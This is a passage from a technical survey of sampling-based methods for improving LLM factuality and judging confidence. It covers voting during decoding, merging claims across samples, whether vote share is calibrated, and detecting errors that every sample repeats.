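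Voting can also take place while the model writes. Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, propose a method called Sample & Select:

1. Sample five versions of the next sentence.
2. Score each version by counting, for every word, how many of the five versions contain it, and averaging the counts.
3. Discard fragments that lack a subject or a verb.
4. Add the highest-scoring sentence to the answer, and repeat from there.

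The last step matters because later sentences then build on the chosen ones. Much of the gain disappeared when Malon and Zhu sampled complete responses first and then voted on their sentences.

The score favors vague answers. A ten-word sentence whose words all appear in all five versions scores 5. If one version adds two words of detail that no other version has, its score falls to (10 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 12 ≈ 4.3, whether or not the detail is true.

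On one set of news articles, Sample & Select raised Llama 2's score on an automatic factuality metric from 0.474 with beam search to 0.619. A second metric, which generates questions and checks the answers, barely changed (0.637 to 0.642). Crowdworkers found unsupported information in 4.6% of the sentences, down from 8.5%. On another news set, whose reference summaries are much shorter, unsupported sentences fell only from 7.7% to 6.1%, and the share of error-free sentences stayed at about 74%. Malon and Zhu didn't count how many facts the summaries contained, but overlap with the human summaries stayed about the same, which suggests they didn't lose much content.

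### Pooling predictions for the next word

The method that Cheng and colleagues propose, integrative decoding, never compares texts explicitly. It samples several drafts, then builds one prompt per draft, containing the question, the draft, and a request to answer the question again. The model processes all the prompts in parallel and writes a single new answer. At each step it picks the token with the highest total

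Σ log p(token | answer so far, question, draft j, question again), summed over all drafts j

and adds that token to the answer in every prompt. Asked for a biography of Harry Potter, for example, the model might produce two drafts that put his birthday in July and one that has it in May. When the new answer reaches "Born on", the prompts with the July drafts favour "July" and outweigh the other.

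Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a token scores low if even one prompt makes it very unlikely. A token with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001 under three prompts has a higher average probability than one with 0.2 under each, but it scores lower. The new answer can also use wording that appears in none of the drafts, because a draft makes any wording with the same meaning more likely.

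Cheng and colleagues tested six open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The headline gains of 11.2, 15.4 and 8.5 percentage points are those of the best model on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Measure | Range of gains over greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness × informativeness | 3.7 to 11.2 points |
| Biographies | Share of statements that are correct | 1.1 to 15.4 points |
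| LongFact | F1, combining precision and recall | 1.6 to 8.5 points |

In the Biographies task, a model must list five achievements of a computer scientist. Consensus-based decoding raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 26.6% to 42.0%. Its average number of correct statements also rose, from 1.28 to 2.00, so the gain didn't come from listing fewer statements. More than half of its statements were still false. LLaMA-2-7B, which started at 16.2%, gained only 1.1 points.

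LongFact asks for detailed descriptions that often run to more than a thousand tokens. Recall here is the number of true facts divided by 128. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 95.7% | 58.3% |
| Universal self-consistency | 95.6% | 58.7% |
| Reflecting on the drafts and rewriting them | 96.0% | 42.2% |
| Rewriting from claims that other drafts support | 96.7% | 42.6% |
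| Integrative decoding | 97.1% | 69.7% |

Both rewriting methods raised precision by a point or less and lost more than a quarter of the true facts. Integrative decoding raised precision by 1.4 points and recall by 11.4. Most of its gain on LongFact therefore came from including more true facts, as it did for most of the other models. Universal self-consistency lowered precision slightly for all six models. However, it chose from only four drafts, because putting more long drafts into one prompt would have exceeded some models' limits, while integrative decoding used 16.

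GPT-4 judged truth on all three benchmarks. It had reference answers for TruthfulQA and Wikipedia extracts for the biographies, which makes those verdicts more trustworthy than judgments made without references. With four drafts, the method took 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding.

### Merging claims from several responses

Choosing one response discards correct claims that appear only in the others. In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) merge responses instead. They split 50 samples into sentences, group the sentences by meaning, and drop every group below a minimum size. The model then writes a single answer from the longest sentence in each remaining group. For questions that ask for a list, they treat each item as a claim, and the model doesn't need to rewrite anything.

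List questions offer a clean test, because a program can score the answers against a reference list without a model as judge. These are the results for ChatGPT on 1,000 such questions:

| Method | Items listed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 5.2 | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| One sample, minus items with little support | 3.6 | 24.2% | 12.5% |
| The sample with the most support | 9.0 | 20.7% | 19.2% |
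| Items merged from all samples by vote | 7.1 | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Items merged after a check against Wikipedia | 40.8 | 13.4% | 29.8% |

Using the vote only to delete items raised precision but lowered recall, while using it to merge items raised both. Thirukovalluru and colleagues scored each sample by adding up the support for all its items. Each extra item could only increase the total, so choosing the best-supported sample produced long lists. In the chemist example, the same rule would pick sample 1, which includes the invented novel, over sample 3, which is identical except that it leaves the novel out.

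For answers in prose, much of the benefit came from merging rather than voting. On ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's single answers contained 37.1% of the reference facts and the merged answers 44.1%, but merging the same number of sentences chosen at random from the samples gave 41.5%. The merged answers were also nearly twice as long as single ones, and this measure doesn't penalise false statements. Voting did matter on the list questions, where wrong items lower the score. Merging groups of items at random there cut precision from 23.0% to 11.9%.

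Consensus graphs, which Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, introduced, work with pieces smaller than sentences:

1. Sample five responses and line up their words with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences.
2. Mark the stretches of text that all five responses share.
3. Have a second model, GPT-4.1 Mini, group the differing passages between these stretches by meaning.
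4. Keep every passage that appears in at least a chosen share of the responses.
5. Have the second model repair the grammar, or abstain if too little is left.

With five responses, a threshold of 0.3 means that a passage must appear in at least two, and a threshold of 0.5 means at least three. A strict threshold can leave odd gaps. The paper's illustration keeps only what three biographies of a Brazilian footballer have in common. The resulting text describes his successful career in Europe, "playing for clubs", without naming the clubs, because the biographies differed on which ones they were.

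Ghosh and colleagues measured precision and the number of true facts in biographies and paragraphs of facts, using a language model to judge each claim against a reference text. At nearly every threshold, no other method they tested beat the graph method on both measures. For Qwen2.5-72B's biographies, the average response had a precision of 0.68, while the graph method at a threshold of 0.3 reached 0.72 with 20.8 true facts. Having the model use the graph to find and correct its own errors gave similar precision (0.71) but only 15.3 true facts.

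Part of the improvement in precision may come from declining to answer, because the scoring counts an abstention as perfectly precise, with no true facts. Skipping a random tenth of the people and leaving the other biographies unchanged would raise precision from 0.68 to about 0.71. But the consensus method didn't skip people at random, and the original biographies of those it skipped had an average precision of only 0.31, so readers were mostly better off without them.

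The best threshold depends on the subject. Ghosh and colleagues found that a low threshold works better for famous people, since a detail that appears in only two of five responses is often true and a high threshold would discard it. Such details are more likely to be invented when the person is obscure, so a high threshold is safer.

Consensus graphs were most effective against fabricated references. When Ghosh and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B for scientific references in support of false claims, its average hallucination rate was 66%. Using consensus graphs with a threshold of 0.5 reduced the rate to 8%, mostly because the system abstained. Invented titles and authors rarely match from one sample to the next, so almost none of them meet the threshold. Extended reasoning didn't have the same effect. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, had a hallucination rate of 74% on the same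 task, even though it was very good at spotting questions with false premises.

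## Is the share of agreeing samples a usable confidence score?

Consensus graphs abstain when too little of the text recurs across responses, so they treat agreement as a sign of confidence, as many other methods do. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption the consistency hypothesis. It is convenient because anyone who has already drawn samples for a vote can compute the vote share without drawing more, but that share isn't necessarily the probability that the answer is right.

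### What a vote share estimates

The vote share estimates the probability that the model gives its most likely answer at the chosen temperature. The share can be calibrated only if that probability is, and the probability changes with temperature even though the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model replies with a single token and, at temperature 1, gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers and rescales them, giving 0.69 and 0.31. At a temperature of 0.4, the first answer has a probability of 0.73. If the model reasons before it answers, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and no simple formula gives the effect on the final answer.

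A vote share also has sampling error. If eight of ten samples agree, the standard error is about 0.13, and a 95% interval for the model's true probability of giving that answer runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. Even ten identical samples are compatible with a probability of 0.74, which would produce ten in a row about 5% of the time.

Small samples also inflate the share, because the winning answer is whichever one happened to come up most often. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the winner's share of ten samples averages 0.62.

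### Other ways to measure agreement

The vote share ignores how the remaining votes fall. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared it with two measures that don't. One is the gap between the shares of the first and second answers. The other uses entropy, which is low when a few answers get most of the votes and high when the votes are scattered:

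H = −Σ p(a) × log p(a), summed over the distinct answers a

Here p(a) is the share of samples that give answer a. Lyu and colleagues turn H into a confidence score by dividing it by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of distinct answers, and subtracting the result from 1.

They illustrate the difference with two questions that have ten answers each. In both, the favourite has 50% of the votes. On the first question a single rival has 49%, while on the second the other nine answers share the rest equally. The scores come out as follows:

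| | One strong rival | Nine weak rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap between first and second | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Entropy-based confidence | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The gap and the entropy score rank the two questions in opposite orders because the gap measures how far the most common answer leads, while entropy measures how widely the samples are spread across answers. If the model's probabilities were calibrated, the most common answer would be right half the time on both questions, and the plain vote share would be the correct confidence score. The other two scores can be better calibrated than the vote share only if the model's probabilities are miscalibrated.

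All three scores need answers that a program can count. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested as a detector of hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024, handles free text by grouping samples that mean the same thing. Two samples go into the same group if a second model finds that each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "She was born in Leeds" entails "She was born in England", but not the reverse, so the two go into separate groups. The method then applies the entropy formula to the groups, adding up the probabilities of the texts in each one, or counting samples if the probabilities are unavailable.

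MBR decoding provides another score, the expected utility of the output it returns, without grouping the samples. The vote share is a special case of this score.

### Combining agreement with token probabilities

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, use the same framework to combine agreement with the model's own token probabilities. In MBR terms, every confidence score corresponds to a loss, the penalty for returning output y when the ideal output was y′. If the loss is 1 whenever the texts differ at all, the expected loss is 1 − p(y | x), which is a score based on token probabilities alone. If the loss is 1 − s(y, y′), where s is a similarity between 0 and 1, the expected loss is the average disagreement with the samples. CoCoA multiplies the second loss by a measure of the model's uncertainty about y, written u(y | x):

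uncertainty = u(y | x) × average of [1 − s(y, y′)] over the samples y′

The factor u can be 1 − p(y | x) or −log p(y | x). Because u doesn't depend on y′, it comes out of the average and leaves a product. A different loss would have given a different formula, so this product is only one of those consistent with the framework.

Multiplying makes the score depend on how the model splits an answer's probability among phrasings, a problem that counting answers had solved. In the Rosenblatt Award example, the answer Sugeno has a probability of 0.6, but the text "Michio Sugeno" has only 0.25. With 1 − p as the uncertainty, CoCoA gives that text 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. If the model had put the whole 0.6 on one phrasing, the score would have been 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, although the answer is equally probable. The product is also zero whenever all the samples match the output, regardless of the token probabilities.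 Even so, Vashurin and colleagues report sizable improvements over earlier scores in question answering, summarising and translation. They also trained a small model to predict the disagreement from the model's internal representation of a single greedy output. This requires no correct answers for training and no sampling afterwards, and they report a negligible loss of quality.

A system can also use expected utility to decide when not to answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) pools outputs from several versions of a model with slightly different weights. All the versions fit the training data, so when they disagree on a question, the data didn't determine the answer. The system ranks inputs by expected utility and answers only those at the top.

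In a test on German-English translation, this ranking worked with random samples from a single model, though pooling several models worked better. It failed completely with beam search outputs from a single model. Beam search tends to return near-copies of one text, so its outputs probably agree on hard sentences as well as easy ones, much like samples drawn at a very low temperature. Daheim and colleagues judged the retained translations by quality metrics, so the test shows that low expected utility predicts poor translations, which is related to but different from predicting false statements.

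### Favourable results

Lyu and colleagues tested agreement on eleven models and nine sets of reasoning questions, drawing 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 yields a score of 0.25.

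| Brier score | Vote share | Entropy | Gap | Best method without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Olmo-7B | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0.514 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.478 |
| Olmo-7B, also tuned on preferences | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.523 |

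For each model, at least one measure of agreement beat every alternative. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the alternatives were confidence levels that the models stated in words or percentages, and GPT-3.5's were less accurate than a constant 50%. For the open models, the only alternative was average token probability, which is a weak competitor. Three to five samples gave much better estimates than one, and the improvement usually levelled off after 15 to 20.

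Lyu and colleagues recommend the gap or entropy for models tuned on human preferences, and the vote share for other models. They base this advice partly on a single pair of Olmo models and say that it may not generalise. The gap can never exceed the vote share, so using it lowers confidence overall. This may explain why it suits preference-tuned models, since lowering confidence improves an overconfident model's Brier score even if the gap is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

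Ordinary voting also did well in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, where its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.076 on competition mathematics and 0.044 on trivia. The paper's own method, which scores agreement by the similarity of embeddings, had ECEs of 0.140 and 0.052 on the same questions. On longer outputs, where ordinary voting isn't possible, the paper's method had ECEs of 0.217 for TruthfulQA and 0.170 for code. Its larger errors are unsurprising, because a similarity score can't naturally be read as a probability.

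These figures depend on how hard the questions are, and harder questions test calibration more strictly. An overconfident score can't have an ECE above the model's error rate, because confidence can't exceed 1. For example, a model that is always certain and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of only 0.05.

### An audit of 265,000 samples

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, ran such a test with 53 students from a graduate computer science class. The students questioned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, the four-option science questions that Bahuguna used, and on AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, for a total of 265,000 samples.

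Agreement weakly predicted correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. The rank correlation between vote share and whether the winning answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation. If few scores tie, 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6, and 0.59 to about 0.85. The correlations were higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38), where each question has only three wrong options.

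The table shows the results on GPQA. The last column follows from the others and from how many answers reached 80% agreement.

| | Mean vote share | Votes that were right | ECE | Wrong when at least 80% agreed | Wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 50% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 | 39% | about 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 28% | about 62% |
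| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 48% | about 65% |

The largest model was the most consistent and the worst calibrated. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its samples agreed. The error rate on those questions was 48%, only slightly below its overall rate of 52%. For mini with reasoning, the error rate was 28% at the same level of agreement, compared with 42% overall.

The ECE in each row is almost exactly the mean vote share minus the accuracy. This happens when a score is too high at every level, so nearly all of the calibration error here is overconfidence.

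Some of the agreement did not depend on the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same favourite answer on only 35% of them and the full GPT-4.1 on 56%. GPT-4.1 mini chose option D only about 16% of the time, regardless of the option's content. If every sample lists the options in the same order, a vote counts a preference for a letter as confidence in an answer. Shuffling the options between samples would reveal that preference.

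This may help explain why strong agreement was such poor evidence of correctness for two small models on the same benchmark, a question Bahuguna left open. Those models also chose among four lettered options and repeated wrong choices. Althoubi's finding that reasoning concentrates errors can't be the whole explanation, because neither model had special training in reasoning.

### How far the audit reaches

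The students wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which versions of the models they used. Ding therefore repeated the main comparison with fixed versions and a single prompt, on 48 questions with 20 samples each. The full model's samples again agreed with each other more than mini's did (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were 48% accurate. The difference in ECE (0.41 against 0.34) was too small to be significant in a test this small. Ding also chose the main comparisons after seeing earlier results.

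The models in the main audit are old by current standards, and most of the prompts asked for an answer without reasoning. Ding ran a smaller check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a mean vote share of 0.94 but was right only 58% of the time, and 36% of its answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the vote was right 63% of the time, only 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong, and the rank correlation was 0.74, higher than any in the main audit.

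Leading models normally score far above 58% on GPQA Diamond, so the choice of questions, the prompts, the answer extraction or the answer key may have lowered these results. Errors in the key would matter most, because they make a unanimous correct answer look like a confident mistake. Ding found that a minority of the questions seemed ambiguous or mislabelled. The audit is good evidence that agreement can be badly miscalibrated, but its error rates don't carry over to current models on other questions.

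### Why base models are calibrated

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) gives the best explanation of why vote share is a usable confidence score in some models and not others. The team took 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the samples with its accuracy. They ran more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models, using TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly every test when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small base models were as well calibrated as large ones.

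This is surprising, because nothing in the training mentions the probability of an answer. The explanation starts from the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true text. Suppose there are two possible answers, and on some set of questions the model gives its favourite 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

−0.6 × log 0.7 − 0.4 × log 0.3 ≈ 0.696

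Lowering the favourite answer's probability to 0.6 on all those questions would cut the loss to about 0.673. So a miscalibrated model could easily be improved, and training should already have made that improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can reduce its loss.

The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. To make the adjustment, a model has to lower the probability of every phrasing of its most likely answer from the first token onwards. It can do this only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. This is easy for the capital of France, but not for a long calculation, because the model doesn't have the result until it has worked through the steps.

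The theory therefore predicts that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration, and on the mathematics problems it did make base models underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most frequent answer was almost always right but received far less than 100% of the votes. To test the theory further, the team trained small add-ons to predict a model's own answer distribution from the question alone. The models for which this was easy were also better calibrated.

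The mechanism applies only to questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA. A model calibrated on trivia in general can still be overconfident on questions that people tend to get wrong.

### What further training changes

Later training often uses a different objective. In reinforcement learning, a model earns the most reward by putting all the probability on the best-scoring answer, even if that answer is right only 60% of the time, and nothing pushes the probability back down to 0.6. In the Apple experiments, many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

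One comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning on calibration fairly well by following a single 7-billion-parameter Mistral model through two further stages of training. Calibration remained fairly good after fine-tuning on example responses, which uses the same kind of loss as the original training, but was much worse after tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The two Olmo models that Lyu and colleagues compared follow the same pattern. The Brier score of the vote share worsened from 0.239 to 0.268 after preference tuning.

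If the loss is responsible for the poor calibration, returning to the original kind of loss should help. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. Further fine-tuning on correct examples restored good calibration. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without correcting the confidence.

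Tuning can also make answers depend more on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) sampled answers to paraphrases of each question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2, and found that wording affected the chat model's answers more. Fifty samples from a single prompt don't show this effect, so a high vote share may partly reflect the prompt's wording. Varying the wording between samples, like shuffling the options, would make agreement harder to achieve and more informative.

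Overconfidence after tuning is common but not inevitable. OpenAI's o1-preview had extensive post-training, and its answer frequencies still roughly matched its accuracy on SimpleQA. The low calibration errors on trivia and competition mathematics also came from tuned models.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning before answering improves calibration. It made base models worse calibrated, but it cut GPT-4.1 mini's ECE from 0.30 to 0.22, and Lyu and colleagues found that explanations improved the Brier scores of larger models. Differences in the models' initial calibration probably explain most of this disagreement. GPT-4.1 mini was overconfident, and reasoning raised its accuracy by six points while its vote share stayed about the same, so the gap between the two shrank. A base model that is already calibrated has no such gap to close. In the Apple tests, tuned models that reasoned were underconfident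 on grade-school problems and overconfident on competition-level ones, so the same vote share can correspond to higher accuracy on easy questions than on hard ones.

For models trained to reason at length, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy rose with agreement across 36 combinations of model and question set, but it stresses that agreement isn't a probability of being right. Its method uses agreement in place of correctness labels. It checks whether two answers to each practice question match, then pools the results over many questions to adjust a simpler confidence score. The adjusted score predicts how often the model would repeat its answer, so it overstates accuracy wherever agreement does.

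### Asking the model how sure it is

Two simple methods give a confidence score without repeated answers. In verbal confidence, the model states a number along with its answer. The other method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of "True" as the score.

Ding compared vote share with verbal confidence and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Vote share had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for verbal confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but with so few questions the differences could be due to chance. The model failed to give a readable verbal confidence for 11 of the questions. Averaging the ranks from all three signals did not improve on the ordering from vote share alone.

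The order reversed on newer models and easier questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 TriviaQA questions. Agreement was the share of three extra samples that matched the original answer.

| AUROC | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 |
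| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of verbal confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

With three samples, agreement can take only four values, so it can't separate the many answers on which all the samples match. Some of those answers were wrong, and more samples would only partly solve this problem. DeepSeek made nine errors and Claude eight, so a single question can shift these figures noticeably. Averaging agreement with verbal confidence helped one model and hurt the other, but neither change was statistically reliable. Still, the gap between the two scores is large, and having the model state its confidence takes almost no extra computation.

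Self-reported confidence also has weaknesses. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the question about the same answers without changing its meaning, the confidence scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Tuned models also seem to favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that the models were significantly more confident when the answer appeared to be theirs.

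The study's accuracy figures also depend on the answer key. Checking the apparent errors by hand raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%, because the automatic scoring had rejected answers such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell".

### Recalibrating with known answers

A developer can correct miscalibrated vote shares by replacing each share with the accuracy measured at that share on questions with known answers. Isotonic regression does this without sorting the answers into fixed groups. It finds the mapping from vote share to confidence that best fits the known results while never giving a higher share a lower confidence.

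Testing agreement as a confidence score requires questions with known answers, because agreement can't reveal a bias that all the samples share. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes this problem using the vote margin, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. Labelled questions show how often the margin is negative, but not which new questions will have a negative margin.

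GPT-4.1's results on GPQA show both the benefit and the limit of recalibration. If a developer relabelled answers with at least 80% agreement as 52% likely to be right and all others as 35%, the ECE on similar questions would fall from 0.41 to nearly zero. Users would no longer see a confidence of 0.89 on answers that are right about half the time, but the new scores would only separate those answers from others that are somewhat less likely to be right. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a correction that keeps the same order does not improve it.

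The correction also applies only to the conditions in which the developer measured it. Changing the temperature, number of samples, prompt, model version or mix of questions changes how often answers with a given vote share are right. A correction learned on GPQA would rate an answer with a 90% vote share as about 52% likely to be right, which would be far too low for simple trivia. Each group also needs enough labelled answers. With 100 answers in a group and an accuracy near one half, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.05.

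### Ranking, abstaining and saving samples

How good a vote share has to be depends on its use. An editor who has time to check 20 of 200 answers can start with those on which the samples agreed least. For this, the vote share only has to rank the answers, not be calibrated. Even with a weak ranking, the editor will find more errors than by checking at random, though unanimous errors will come last.

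Abstaining is more demanding, because someone has to set a threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs 3, and declining to answer is worth 0. Answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 75%. A user who took vote share at face value might answer whenever at least 80% of the samples agreed. On the GPQA questions, the average result per answer would be

GPT-4.1: 0.52 − 3 × 0.48 = −0.92

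GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first: 0.72 − 3 × 0.28 = −0.12

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = +0.20

The same threshold produces a large loss with one model and a gain with another. Testing it on labelled questions first would show which case applies. If no threshold reaches 75% accuracy, the system should decline to answer that kind of question.

Agreement is most dependable for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once a consensus has formed, and it used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50 with the same error rate. For GPT-4.1 mini with reasoning, it used 82% fewer samples. The rule works because it only has to predict whether further samples would change the vote, which agreement measures directly, and not whether the winning answer is true.

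Sending low-agreement questions to larger models is a riskier way to use the same score. In Ding's simulation, a system that did this reached at most 36% accuracy, compared with 34% when questions were sent at random and 40% when GPT-4.1 mini answered everything. The vote share did identify harder questions, but the top model's answers were more consistent than mini's without being more accurate.

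## What can catch an error that every sample repeats?

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, drawing more samples only makes the answer look more certain. Recalibration doesn't help either, because it gives every unanimous answer the same confidence, right or wrong. Catching the error takes evidence that the samples don't contain, such as another model's response to the answer, the first model's answers to other questions, or a document. Using another model works only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Estimates of how often it does range from about 10% to 87% across studies.

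### Errors that don't scatter

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. They took each model's greedy answer to a question and, if it was wrong, drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent only if all 15 samples meant the same as the greedy answer.

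Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion were tested on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 300 scattered errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each. The larger model makes half as many errors, but the share that can't be detected by comparing samples rises from a quarter to a half.

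The number of errors that every sample repeats depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model replies with a single token and, at temperature 1, gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.82 and the right one 0.18. Fifteen samples would all be wrong only about 5% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to about 0.95, and all 15 samples would be wrong about half the time. So for some of these errors, the samples would disagree at a higher temperature. Larger models may also just concentrate their probability on fewer answers, which would make every sample repeat some errors that previously varied, without adding any new false beliefs.

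Newer models also repeat errors across samples. In a small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. But three matching samples are a much weaker requirement than 15.

### How detectors cope

Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the two kinds of error separately, each against the same number of right answers. One detector was a probe, a small classifier that judges an answer from the model's internal states and must be trained on questions with known answers. The table shows the range of AUROC over the four models and two question sets.

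| Detector | Scattered errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's own states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Most of semantic entropy's collapse follows from how the errors were defined. Tan and colleagues computed it from ten new samples at the same temperature they had used to identify the errors. An answer that a model has given 15 times in a row will usually come up ten more times, so its entropy will usually be zero, the lowest possible value. A right answer can at best tie with it, and AUROC counts a tie as half a win. If 80% of the right answers also have zero entropy, AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. AUROC can slightly exceed 0.5 only because the ten new samples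 for an error sometimes disagree. Semantic entropy does miss errors that every sample repeats, but these figures don't show how well it works on an ordinary mixture of errors.

The drop for token probability is also partly built in, since an answer that a model always repeats tends to be probable. But the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't force the probe to do worse, so its decline is more informative and suggests that these errors look more like right answers even inside the model. An AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 is still far better than guessing, so the internal states contain some evidence that the samples don't. The probe is less dependable on unfamiliar material. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one question set and tested it on the other, its AUROC on self-consistent errors was only 0.69 to 0.79.

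### A second model as reader

The last row of the table is the remedy that Tan and colleagues propose, a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer, and another small classifier judges the answer from the verifier's internal states. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × own probe + λ × verifier's probe

The weight λ was chosen on separate questions. The verifier reads the answer only once and generates nothing, so using it takes much less computation than sampling from a second model.

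The verifier may help because it makes different mistakes from the original model or because it has more knowledge. Tan and colleagues tested verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ, where the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. A Llama verifier with 3 billion parameters did slightly worse alone (0.813), but combining the two raised AUROC to 0.845, so the small model added information that the original probe lacked. Using Llama-3.1-70B as the verifier raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best setting ignored the original model's probe and reached 0.869. Much of the benefit from large verifiers therefore seems to come from their greater knowledge.

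Other checks don't need labelled questions. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares how similar a model's answers are to one another with how similar they are to the answers of other models of about the same size. A large gap means the model's answers agree with one another but not with those of the other models. In tests with five models on ten tasks with long answers, when a model's own samples agreed, disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers than on correct ones. Adding the gap to the usual measure of disagreement among a model's own samples improved decisions about when to abstain.

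*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to measure how improbable the words of an answer are. A high score suggests an error, but a correct answer could also score high if its wording is unusual or the second model never learned it.

### Other questions for the same model

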